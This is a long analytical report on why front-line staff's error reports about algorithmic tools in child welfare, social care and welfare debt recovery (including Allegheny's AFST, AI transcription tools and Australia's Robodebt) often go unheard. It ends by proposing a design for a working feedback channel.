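The caseworkers were right that the tool ignored the new report, as they had learned in training, but they also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, and the model did not use those records. Their three hours of training had covered the sources of the data, although some admitted that they had not read the materials. Douglas County told its staff more than Allegheny did, and they still guessed wrong, which complicates the criticism of Allegheny's secrecy. Training before the launch may be less useful than an explanation next to each score.

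Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, they reconsidered the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, and took the uncertainty more seriously. In the other, they had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. The score was 20, and one caseworker no longer felt comfortable with the decision. The caseworker messaged the colleagues handling the open referral about the new concerns and suggested combining the two referrals.

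Two is a small number, even allowing for the referrals that teams discussed without a score. Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical association between the scores and the teams' decisions, which they take as further evidence that the tool rarely changed anyone's mind. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) also found almost no relationship between scores and screen-ins in its trial, with or without the tool, yet teams that had the tool chose better which children to investigate. A score can therefore help a team think without bringing its decisions closer to the score.

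Nobody seems to have passed on the caseworkers' criticisms at the time. Eiermann and colleagues describe no route by which remarks in a meeting reached the developers. The tool has since changed, but they do not connect the changes with anything the teams said. They thank Ruby Richards, the county's director of human services, for comments on earlier drafts, so she may have learned of the criticisms from the paper.

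### Talking by choice and talking by procedure

In Douglas County, the procedure required colleagues to talk. Each team also formed a view of the family before it saw the score, so its members could compare the two. In Allegheny, discussion depended on someone choosing to ask a colleague nearby, and the screener saw the score before making a recommendation. An agency that wants to preserve discussion could reasonably prefer the Douglas arrangement.

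But the comparison does not show that team meetings prevent the decline that Allegheny's staff described. The Douglas recordings come from the tool's early days, while the Allegheny interviews took place about five years after launch. Douglas teams may also have become quieter by their fifth year. The Douglas score did not set a default decision, whereas Allegheny's staff faced defaults and monthly meetings about overrides. The Douglas evidence consists of recorded conversations, while the Allegheny evidence is mostly people's memories of them. The Douglas caseworkers also knew that researchers were watching, which could have made them more careful or more talkative.

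Recording the same teams soon after a launch and again several years later would show whether critical discussion declines. To find out why, an agency could introduce the tool in several offices and promise prompt answers to criticism in only some of them. If discussion lasted longer in those offices, the workers' explanation that it fades when criticism goes unanswered would be much stronger.

The randomised trial by Grimon and Mills offers the best evidence on how a score affects discussion of a family. Teams of about five people wrote notes together as they considered each referral, and the trial randomised whether they could see the score. When they could see it, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention other children or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's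 history, which let the team consider what had changed. The tool's benefits for children were concentrated in complicated referrals, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes.

The notes vary a lot in detail, and the finding about children and custody was only marginally significant. But Grimon and Mills found no significant change in how long teams talked, so the tool apparently changed what they discussed without replacing the discussion.

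None of this evidence measures criticism of the tool, and meetings about a family are not designed to produce such criticism. The Douglas teams explained why a score was wrong and then moved on to the next referral. Because they questioned only the scores they disagreed with, they would also miss some faults. If a broken search makes a dangerous family look safe and the team has wrongly reached the same conclusion, nobody will investigate the score. Allegheny's screeners had no formal meeting, but they came closer to testing the tool because they reran it. A team could both discuss scores and test the tool if someone wrote down each objection and a person with access to the model checked a sample of the disputed scores, along with some that nobody had questioned.

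### AI assistants and asking a colleague

Chatbots could reduce discussion more directly, because a worker who can ask the software may not ask a colleague. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 248 American office workers who regularly used AI. They read descriptions of work tasks, some done with AI and some without, and rated how much they would want a particular colleague's feedback. Their ratings were 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale when the description included AI. One participant said they would still value the colleague's help but need it less.

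The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points. It was smaller, and not statistically significant, when the worker wanted reassurance about their own view of a task. Seeking reassurance is the closest of the four tasks to a screener checking a doubt with a colleague, so the result is mildly encouraging. Participants were more inclined to ask for help when colleagues could see the AI conversation than when it was private. Several said they would then not have to explain the problem from the beginning.

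The study asked participants what they would do with imaginary colleagues, and people may behave differently in a real office. It also excluded people who distrusted AI, who might be quicker to consult a colleague. Chow and colleagues cite a survey of service employees in China in which those who worked more with AI sought less help, but that was not a study of public agencies either.

There is more recent evidence on how many public service workers use AI than on how they consult each other. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* reports that 68% of 3,362 public employees had used generative AI at work by March 2025. Among those in social welfare and housing, 49% had. The survey covered their tasks, productivity and concerns, so it doesn't show whether they now ask colleagues less often. In *AI in the Workplace* (2026), interviewers asked eight healthcare workers to imagine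 sharing their work with AI. Two expected more meaningful communication with colleagues, and two expected fewer conversations.

Findings about chatbots may not apply to risk scores. A chatbot can answer a question that a worker would otherwise have asked a colleague, but a risk score of 19 with no explanation gives colleagues something to discuss.

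## How an error report travels and where it stops

To get an algorithmic tool corrected, a worker who thinks an output, a piece of data or a rule is wrong has to send an error report to someone who could correct it. That person may work in another department or for a contractor, and may never have handled a case. Complaining to a colleague or working around the problem does not correct the tool.

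### Seven stages

An error report can fail at any of seven stages, though in a small agency one person might handle several of them.

| Stage | What has to happen | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A worker sees that an output is wrong | The output looks plausible, or the worker has no time to check it |
| Attribution | The worker concludes that the tool is at fault | The worker cannot see the inputs and assumes the records explain the output |
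| Recording | The worker writes the problem down | The software has no place for it, or writing it up takes too long |
| Delivery | The report reaches someone with authority over the tool | It stops with a supervisor or a help desk |
| Diagnosis | Someone finds the cause | The analyst sees a single odd case and no pattern |
| Repair | Someone changes the data, the model or the rule | Leaders regard the fault as a policy choice, or will not pay to fix it |
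| Reply | The worker learns what happened | Nobody answers, or the answer defends the tool |

Allegheny County's hotline staff had trouble telling what caused a score because the AFST does not give reasons. One call screener told Kawakami and colleagues that staff "constantly get into a place where we're assuming" that one factor explains a score. Some staff thought that poor families and families from racial minorities got higher scores, but could not tell whether the model used race and income or something associated with them. Another screener wondered whether a dead relative's records could still affect a child's score.

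The question about the dead relative would make a good error report because an analyst could look up the answer. "This score seems too high" gives the analyst much less to check.

### The feedback field in Allegheny

The AFST's designers intended the written reasons supervisors gave for overriding scores to double as feedback on scores that might be wrong. Supervisors write these reasons while the case is fresh, and each concerns a particular family whose data an analyst can examine.

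A supervisor's reason for an override can be sound without helping anyone find the error in the tool. A supervisor might write that the child is 15, the only allegation is truancy and nobody has raised a safety concern. That justifies the decision to a manager, but it does not tell an analyst which record or rule produced the score. Staff could also send comments and questions to the tool's maintainers, but only an override required a written explanation. A supervisor who doubted a high score but followed it could write nothing, so the maintainers would not hear about the doubt.

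Staff also had little reason to write more than they had to. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that usually no one acknowledged reading the comments, and felt that writing these "narratives" was a waste of time. Another worker said "there's no point" in giving feedback. Those who did get replies rarely found them useful or easy to understand, and both screeners and supervisors described some as dismissive or even hostile.

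One worker said, "The input does not feel like a two-way street." In this worker's account, staff who used the feedback function got an explanation of "why the score is actually right". Nobody seemed to consider that the staff might have observed something the algorithm had missed. Some staff gave up sending feedback.

This account comes from the staff. Kawakami and colleagues do not quote the replies or interview the people who wrote them, so readers cannot judge how hostile the replies were. The replies may also have been correct. If the software found the right records and applied the model properly, an analyst could truthfully say that the score was right. But the worker might have been objecting that an absent father's records should not count at all, and explaining how the model counted them would not answer that objection.

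The county did act on some of what staff told it. For example, it added the allegation categories, but news of the change did not reach some workers, so they had no reason to think that complaining had ever achieved anything.

### Futility and fear

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). Loyalty can keep people from leaving long enough for their complaints to work. Hirschman worried that easy exit could weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality may leave first.

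A call screener cannot switch to a rival risk score, but can resign, or keep running the tool but ignore its score. Ignoring it is also a kind of exit. The worker loses almost nothing by doing this, and managers may never notice. The family cannot take its case to another child-protection agency and probably never sees the score, so it depends on staff to complain.

Hirschman's account does not fully explain why people who stay also keep quiet. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, two American management scholars, took up that question in a 2000 paper on what they called organisational silence. They argued that employees in some organisations come to believe that speaking up about problems is not worth the effort and that it is dangerous. They traced these beliefs partly to managers who fear negative feedback and assume that they know best. The paper did not test this theory, but it distinguishes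 two reasons for silence that look the same to a manager.

Workers who think reporting errors is futile and workers who are afraid to report them need different remedies. The first group needs to see that somebody reads the reports and sometimes fixes things. The second needs protection, such as anonymous reporting or a rule that keeps error reports out of performance reviews. An anonymous suggestion box may not make reporting seem less futile, and could make it seem more so if nobody can reply to the person who used it. Prompt, detailed replies will not reassure someone who believes that managers are counting complaints.

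Staff in Allegheny seem to have stopped reporting errors mostly because they thought it was futile. They talked about wasted time and about having given up. But they may also have been afraid. Workers thought the administration might look down on disagreement, and they knew about the monthly meetings on overrides. Kawakami and colleagues left participant codes off a few sensitive quotations to make the speakers harder to identify, and the remark about the two-way street appears without one. Faster answers alone might have persuaded some staff to write again but left others silent.

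### A worked example

An invented example shows how much silence can cost. Suppose an office uses a tool on N cases a week. The tool is wrong in a share p of them, and staff notice a share d of the wrong outputs. They report a share r of what they notice, and the agency acts on a share a of those reports. Then:

Useful reports per week = N × p × d × r × a

Suppose the office handles 400 cases a week and the tool is wrong in 2% of them, which is eight cases. If staff notice half of these errors and report half of the ones they notice, the agency receives two reports a week. If it acts on half of those, it acts on one. But if staff become discouraged and report only 5% of the errors they notice, the agency acts on one report every ten weeks, even though the tool's error rate and staff's ability to spot errors haven't changed.

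The delay matters because an analyst usually needs several similar cases to find a cause. If all the errors come from one fault and it takes three useful reports to identify the fault, the first office needs about three weeks, during which the tool produces 24 wrong outputs. The discouraged office needs about 30 weeks, during which the tool produces 240.

In a real office these shares would affect one another. If the agency cuts the share of reports it acts on from a half to 5%, the flow falls to one useful report every ten weeks. Staff may then notice that nothing happens and cut the share of noticed errors they report to 5% too, which leaves one useful report every hundred weeks. More training in spotting errors would not help this office much, because even if staff noticed every wrong output, there would still be only one useful report every 50 weeks.

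The formula leaves out false alarms, and these may explain some of the replies that Allegheny's staff resented. If workers in the first office also doubt 5% of the 392 correct outputs and report half of those doubts, the analyst receives almost ten mistaken reports a week along with the two correct ones. Replying that the tool was right would then be correct about five times out of six, so a defensive reply can be reasonable in most individual cases. But it is a terrible policy, because an analyst who always gave that reply would miss every fault.

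### Why fewer overrides can mislead managers

Managers who count overrides could easily mistake this kind of silence for success. In another invented office, the tool sets 100 high-risk defaults a month. Supervisors think 40 of them are wrong and override all 40. A year later they override only 20.

If overrides fall from 40 a month to 20, the tool may have improved, so that supervisors now disagree with only 20 of its defaults. Supervisors may also have learned from the tool and now take seriously some families they used to dismiss. Or they may still disagree with 40 defaults but have stopped contesting half of them. The monthly report shows 20 overrides in all three cases, but in the last one, 20 families a month get an investigation that a supervisor thought unnecessary.

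Error reports would also fall in all three cases, so they can't show the manager which one applies. The manager needs to know what supervisors think about the defaults they accept, and could find out by having them record a view of a sample of cases before they see the score.

The second explanation is plausible in Allegheny. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they were less likely to disagree with the AFST than before, partly because they had given up on improving it. The study did not compare this impression with the county's override figures. But a manager who saw overrides fall could not tell from the figures alone that some workers had given up.

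The problem gets worse if someone uses those decisions to build or judge the next model. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that a tool could learn from patterns in many workers' overrides, an idea that Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues had explored in 2021. This is a good way to use staff knowledge as long as overrides reflect what staff think. Once people have stopped contesting scores they consider wrong, however, their acceptance looks like agreement in the records. A model trained on those records could learn that truant teenagers with high scores should be investigated, because supervisors kept sending them to investigation. An evaluation that treats staff agreement as evidence of accuracy would have the same flaw, and would rate the tool highest when staff were most discouraged.

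The AFST is less exposed to this than some tools because it predicts whether a judge will order a removal, which staff do not decide when they screen a call. But an investigation may uncover things that lead to a removal, so a default that nobody contests can still affect the outcomes that a later version learns from.

### Fixing the case and leaving the tool alone

Instead of reporting a fault, some workers change what they enter so that the tool gives a result they can accept. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes this at a non-profit agency in Wisconsin that manages foster care under a state contract. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 people.

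The state requires the agency to use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment. A caseworker scores 104 items about a child, using information from the foster parents. The caseworker does this within 30 days of the child's arrival or move to a new home, and then every six months. The assessment's designers wanted to help the people around a child communicate and plan care. The state's algorithm uses the same scores to recommend mental health services, choose a level of foster home from 1 to 5 and set the foster parents' pay.

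Caseworkers found several faults in this arrangement. CANS covers only a child's behaviour over the past 30 days, so it misses problems that staff can predict. One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care, so staff raised the child's scores in advance. The algorithm also cuts the payment when a child's behaviour improves, which penalises foster parents who do the job well. And it can recommend a residential centre that has no room, in which case staff alter the scores so that the child can go somewhere else.

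Pay was the most common of the reasons Saxena and Guha describe in detail for changing scores. Good foster homes were scarce and the basic rate was low, so caseworkers exaggerated children's needs to keep a placement from collapsing. Some foster parents also pressed for higher scores because they regarded what they had received for a previous child, say $1,500, as their standard rate. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to raise a payment without attracting attention.

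Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", a more sympathetic term than gaming. The agency's programme director agreed, viewing CANS as in effect a policy and saying that front-line staff have always had to interpret and bend policies to make them work for people.

Such repair must largely hide the fault. The state's database contains the altered scores, so an official looking at it would see a child with serious needs, a suitable placement and a matching payment, and the tool would appear to be working. The agency could not easily correct this impression because it could not download its own case data from the state's system to study its practice.

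Some symptoms did surface. Policymakers had expected costs to fall as children got better, but the agency's data specialists knew of cases in which payments kept rising. The exaggerated scores also led to children getting therapy they did not need. But someone who did not know about the edits could conclude from the rising payments that children were getting sicker or that foster parents were greedy, and would have little reason to suspect the rule that cuts pay when a child improves.

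Even inside the agency, no one knew everything that was wrong with CANS. A clinical therapist knew that children's behaviour often gets worse when therapy starts to work, so a worse score could be a sign of progress. The caseworkers were unaware of this problem and mostly complained about the parts of CANS that affected their own daily work. An analyst would have needed to hear from both groups to understand the tool's problems.

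The study gives stronger evidence of how repair works than of how common it was. It covers one agency, only two of the 20 people interviewed were case managers, and it relies mainly on staff accounts rather than a count of altered scores. Its findings also don't imply that caseworkers should have stopped altering scores, because entering the honest score may lose a child's foster home, and repeated moves harm children. A ban on editing would improve the data but put children at risk of those moves. A form that let caseworkers enter the honest score and then add a separate adjustment with a reason would help the child just as quickly and leave a record of the fault.

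### False sentences in social care records

Tools that write text create a similar problem, because correcting their mistakes is part of the normal work. AI transcription tools record a conversation and turn it into a case note, a summary or a draft assessment. Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 British local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studied these tools in social work across 17 local authorities and conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used them. The interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for people who use social care.

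Most of the social workers liked the tools, an important difference from the AFST. Some halved their time on documents, and one could finally work normal hours. But even enthusiasts had seen errors. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described several at CELCIS's February 2026 webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* One draft included symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker caught and removed them. Other drafts contained the wrong people's names, or focused on the weather and somebody's pets when the important matter was that the parents' intense arguments were distressing a child.

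The social workers were confident that they caught such errors in their own records, but several had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' work. If all social workers caught all their own errors, nobody would find any in a colleague's file. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes, while others checked line by line and saved no time. Parker adds that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to spot than a false statement. A reader could approve every summary individually and never see the pattern.

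When a social worker catches an error, the obvious fix is to delete the sentence. The record is then correct, but nobody else knows what the tool wrote unless someone keeps the draft and compares it with the final version. Staff may notice many errors and report hardly any, even if they are neither discouraged nor afraid, because correcting the record completes their task.

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that staff must edit every note and take responsibility for it before copying it into the council's case system. First-line managers then check that records are personal to the family and do not look machine-made. Morgan says that records have become more detailed and accurate, and that staff in the pilot saved up to nine hours a week. These precautions are sensible, but managers read the notes after staff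 have edited them, so they learn very little about how the tool performs.

Fear may also discourage reports here. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccurate AI-generated notes. To report a false sentence in last month's record, a social worker would have to admit having missed it and, if they had used a general chatbot without permission, admit that too. Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* describes a discussion in which some participants considered whether the regulator could issue guidance to stop AI problems from becoming fitness-to-practise cases. Others asked whether detailed guidance would weaken the principle that social workers answer for their own work. That principle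 gives people a good reason to check a draft carefully, but it also makes it riskier to report an error they find later.

Nobody knows how often errors get into care records. Bruff said councils mostly evaluate the tools one authority at a time and focus on efficiency, partly because they often bought them to cope with scarce resources. A few councils evaluated them in much more depth, and others wanted to but lacked the resources. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found a related problem in health services, where AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*).

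If a social worker does report an error, the report may have to pass through three organisations. The council buys the product from a supplier, which builds it on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that often comes from another company. The supplier might be able to change its instructions to the model or add a check for invented statements, but it may be unable to fix a fault in the model itself. Meanwhile, the social worker remains responsible for the note.

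Use of these tools is likely to grow. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) announced British government guidance, published on 20 November 2026, to help more care services use AI. A council could check how often its tool invents things by keeping a sample of drafts, with suitable protection for the families, and comparing them with the recordings. It could then check the final records to see how many of the tool's errors the social workers had missed.

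## Robodebt: warnings from staff that changed nothing

Staff at Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare office, reported that an algorithmic tool was wrong, and one of them wrote directly to the head of its department. The tool, which became known as Robodebt, calculated welfare debts automatically from tax records. It was unlawful but ran for more than four years. Centrelink was part of the Department of Human Services (DHS), which later became Services Australia, while a separate Department of Social Services (DSS) handled welfare policy. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

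### How averaging produced false debts

A welfare recipient's entitlement depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but DHS used a tax office figure for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), DHS spread the person's annual employment income evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, DHS invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income. If they failed to show this, DHS demanded money back.

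This works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits in those months. For the other 13 fortnights, the worker has no job, truthfully reports no income and receives A$500 a fortnight. For simplicity, this invented example assumes that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

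| In each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the worker appears to owe A$5,850 but owes nothing. Payslips would prove this, but the scheme covered tax years as far back as 2010–11, and few people keep payslips from a casual job for that long.

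The annual figure was still a useful lead, because a large gap could mean that someone had concealed earnings. Before 2015, Centrelink staff checked such gaps and used averaging sparingly, according to evidence reported by The Canberra Times. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt.

The Services Australia (2025) annual report for 2024–25 dates the affected debts to July 2015–November 2019 and says the agency had refunded more than A$753.4 million. CityNews reports that the government wrongly recovered money from 381,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The larger figure may include people who received a debt notice but never paid.

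### What staff told their managers

Many warnings got no further than a local manager. In an anonymous submission to the Royal Commission, a former employee said that staff at one service centre saw from the first day that averaging misrepresented how their customers worked. They raised this at staff meetings, but managers told them "in very strong terms" to stop and threatened those who wanted to take the matter higher. Johnson (2023) quotes this submission and several others in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*. Another describes a colleague who was not invited back after telling a planning meeting that the idea was illegal.

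Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions from 2014 to 2017, gave evidence at a hearing. Earlier debts had come with an explanation from the debt team, but Robodebt debts did not, and nobody trained the reviewers to assess them. Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* quotes Baker as saying that whenever staff raised concerns, "we were told the system was working as intended". The reply was true in a narrow sense, because the software was averaging incomes as its designers meant it to, but Baker was objecting to the design.

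Bannister also reports the evidence of "Ms Smith" (a pseudonym), who had worked at Centrelink for more than 20 years. After helping several distressed customers, she told higher management that the process might be generating false debts. DHS formally cautioned her and stopped her from serving customers with debt problems. This took her away from the cases in which she had been noticing errors. Colleagues who heard about the caution would also have had good reason to keep quiet.

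Some staff gave up objecting. One anonymous employee wrote, "I stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong." Another described seeing an A$10,000 debt disappear in under an hour after a client said she would take her own life. If that account is accurate, someone at DHS could cancel a debt quickly, but doing so did not change the method that had produced it.

The anonymous submissions are weaker evidence than the testimony, because nobody could question the people who wrote them, and people with a grievance were more likely to write. The Community and Public Sector Union's *Government response Robodebt Royal Commission Report* similarly says that the union's members were "ignored, silenced and even threatened". The union had an interest in saying so, but two witnesses at the hearings described much the same treatment, and a third had put her objections in writing at the time.

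### Colleen Taylor's emails

That third witness was Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland. In early 2016 she emailed her supervisor and the Compliance Help Desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She called this a fraudulent act. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, cites the Royal Commission's report as the source of the emails. Taylor's error report was unusually good because it identified the fault and the harm that would follow, and anyone with access to a few files could have checked it.

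By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism. In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (official head) of DHS, told staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated and recovered debts. Taylor knew this was wrong, and in February she wrote back that Campbell was being misled and that the previous 18 months had brought "a very dramatic change".

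The department received the email, headed "Respectful correction", and drafted a reply. The email and the drafts are both exhibits of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor then met senior officials, who assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change.

The official description of the method made Taylor's warning easier to dismiss. DHS had used averaging occasionally before 2015, but had since made it the normal method and dropped the checks that staff used to make first. Because the formula was not new, an official could say that nothing had changed, and anyone who accepted this would conclude that Taylor had misunderstood. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the Royal Commission called it a falsehood to claim that nothing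 had changed.

The delay affected many people. The same document lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the two later phases of the scheme. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after Taylor wrote to Campbell, though not every review led to a false debt.

### The pressure to deliver savings

Robodebt was a budget measure, which made problems with it harder to report. Baker said that DHS told staff in 2015 that the new system would recover billions of dollars. A manager who passed on a warning was also questioning whether the government would collect the money it expected.

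The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of federal officials, investigated some of those involved. It found that many had focused on delivering savings and lost sight of the legal and ethical risks. Almost all failed to challenge the scheme as concerns emerged, and too few of those who received assurances checked them. SBS reported that staff at DHS felt unable to raise risks because senior leaders were intimidating, and that colleagues often treated criticism as a delay to government policy.

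Andrew Podger, a former public service commissioner, thinks the problem starts with department heads. They used to hold permanent posts but now serve five-year terms, which he argues makes them unsure how ministers will receive unwelcome advice. That may explain some of their caution with ministers, but it explains less well why a local manager would threaten staff for raising a problem at a team meeting.

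The savings did not materialise. The New Daily (2024) reports that the government agreed in 2020 to pay A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation.

### The lawyers' warnings and the misled Ombudsman

Officials in Canberra had raised the central objection before the scheme began. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director at DSS, called the proposal flawed because the law required employment income to be assessed fortnightly. In January 2015 Murray Kimber, a branch manager there, said it would need new legislation. Kimber drafted an email saying that neither policy nor law supported the proposal, but Macdonald notes that the wording was softened before it was sent. At DHS, an assistant director worried that nobody had tested the idea with lawyers or policy staff. The director shared the worry but felt there was too little time to hold the proposal back.

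Front-line Centrelink workers could see that the debts were false, and policy officials at DSS had advice that the method was probably unlawful. If someone had put the two together in 2016, it would have been much harder to treat Taylor's complaint as one employee's opinion.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's March 2026 report helps explain why the legal warnings had so little effect. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of them, Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee. The Royal Commission had found that the version Cabinet saw did not mention averaging or the legal problem with it.

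Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme, two years after she had emailed her own concerns about averaging. The Royal Commission found that DSS had falsely told the Ombudsman that DHS revised its use of averaging after the lawyers objected. DSS gave this explanation in early 2017, while Centrelink's staff were hearing that nothing had changed, and both statements made it easier to set a warning aside.

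In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and DHS restarted the scheme, which it had paused in January. From then on, a manager could answer a worried employee by pointing to an independent report. The Ombudsman might have reached the same view with full information, though that seems unlikely given what the 2014 advice said.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in early 2015. But it was investigating whether they had acted corruptly in a few specific events, not whether they had listened to staff. The Australian Public Service Commission found that Campbell had breached the code of conduct 12 times. The New Daily reports that the breaches included responding inadequately to public criticism and whistleblowers' complaints.

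Staff warnings had not changed the scheme, but legal action did. In September 2019, during a court challenge, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not show that someone had been overpaid. The government stopped relying on such data alone two months later.

### Recommendations 13.1 and 13.2

Two recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) deal directly with front-line staff. Under Recommendation 13.1, Services Australia would engage in "genuine and receptive consultation" with them when it designs and introduces new programs. Under Recommendation 13.2, staff would have better ways to give feedback, and managers would have constructive processes to "review and respond" to it. Both are forms of consultation, and neither would let staff stop a program they believed to be unlawful.

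The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. In response to recommendation 13.2, it promised that agencies would have processes to gather feedback from front-line staff, and added that Services Australia already had various such processes. It made no specific promise that managers would reply. This omission is significant because DHS had received plenty of feedback about Robodebt and had mostly failed to deal with it.

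A year later, the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) marked both recommendations "Implemented". Around the same time, the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* said that Services Australia had implemented 25 of the 26 recommendations it led, although 11 still awaited final independent assurance. By June 2025 the agency counted 21 as fully implemented, two as partly implemented and three as still under external review. The number probably fell because the agency used a stricter definition, not because progress was reversed. The two partly implemented recommendations concern data-matching and tribunal cases, but the agency did not name the three under review.

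A briefing that Services Australia (2025) prepared in July provides some evidence of real activity, listing staff surveys, round-table meetings, a register of systemic issues and a dedicated feedback tool. The register could be valuable because if 30 offices reported the same fault, someone reading it might notice the pattern, which a help desk answering one email at a time could easily miss. The agency also has senior executives spend time in front-line work, and a third had done so within about six months of the program's start in May 2024.

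The same briefing describes a fault in 2025 that put wrong income figures into some customers' annual payment summaries. The agency withheld the doubtful summaries from the tax office, wrote to the people affected and assigned more than 100 staff to correct the records by hand. This was far better than sending out wrong figures and waiting for customers to disprove them. The briefing does not mention who first noticed the problem, so the episode does not show that the agency now acts on staff reports.

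For that, the agency would need to publish how many reports staff make, how many lead to a change and how long a reply takes. The briefing gives none of these figures. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that an outside auditor examined the data-matching reforms and found them incomplete. The reforms on staff feedback deserve a similar check. They also cover only one agency. The health department, which runs the aged-care assessment tool, was free to remove its assessors' override without following either recommendation.

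### Why the channels were not enough

Centrelink's staff could raise concerns in team meetings, with supervisors or through a help desk, and Taylor emailed the secretary. Her warning got past the early stages where most error reports fail and reached the person with the most authority over the tool, but nobody who received it had to check whether it was true.

DHS could have checked the staff's warnings fairly easily by taking 200 averaged debts, asking the employers for payroll records and counting how many debts were real. It could have done so without suspending the budget measure. A department cannot suspend a measure every time someone objects, since staff complain about most new systems. The check would have settled an argument that went on for years, but only if the managers responsible for the savings could not suppress the result.

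A Dutch case suggests that a warning from someone more senior might not have helped. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated many thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay large sums in childcare benefits, sometimes over minor gaps in their paperwork. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in an internal memo that it had acted reprehensibly towards one group of parents whose benefits it had stopped, and that it should compensate them. The Dutch national ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 families in the same group and also recommended compensation that August. The government agreed to pay only after an independent advisory committee made the same recommendation in November 2019.

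The Dutch parliament's inquiry questioned Palmen in public in 2020 and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December. The government resigned a month later. The memorandum dealt with how officials had treated parents rather than with a software fault, and Palmen was a specialist at headquarters, not a front-line worker. Palmen's superiors could not assume, as Taylor's managers could of a compliance officer, that the person warning them did not understand the law. The parents in that group still waited more than two and a half years.

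## Feedback channels that staff can use and trust

A feedback channel carries error reports to the people who run a tool and brings their replies back. To work better than Colleen Taylor's email about Robodebt, it must require someone to check what staff report. It must also be quick enough to use between cases and safe enough for staff with something awkward to report.

### Seven parts of a working channel

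Each part of the channel deals with a way in which error reports commonly fail. The deadlines here are illustrative.

| Part | How it could work | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A report made inside the case screen | A button attaches the output, the tool's version and the data behind the output. The worker picks a suspected cause and can add a sentence | Staff have no time to write, or they write something too vague to check |
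| A named owner | One post, with a deputy, answers for every report | Reports stop at a help desk |
| Sorting by severity | The owner first checks reports of immediate danger and faults that could affect many people | An urgent fault waits behind complaints about layout |
| A deadline for reply | Staff get an acknowledgement in one working day and a finding in ten | Staff decide that nobody reads their reports |
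| A log open to all staff | Everyone can read each problem and its status, without names | Ten people each think they have seen a single odd case |
| Authority to suspend the tool | The owner can switch off a default, or the whole tool, during a check | A suspected fault goes on affecting people while leaders argue |
| A record of what changed | A dated note explains each change and lists the reports behind it | Staff never learn that a report worked, and rely on old ideas about the tool |

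Suppose a call screener in Allegheny County gets an AFST score of 19 for a boy whose father has not seen him for 12 years. The screener presses the button and selects "person not relevant". The owner finds six similar reports in the log, and an analyst reruns all seven cases, leaving out the absent parent in each. If most of the scores fall sharply, the owner has evidence of a pattern. The county's existing feedback field seems to have rarely produced such evidence.

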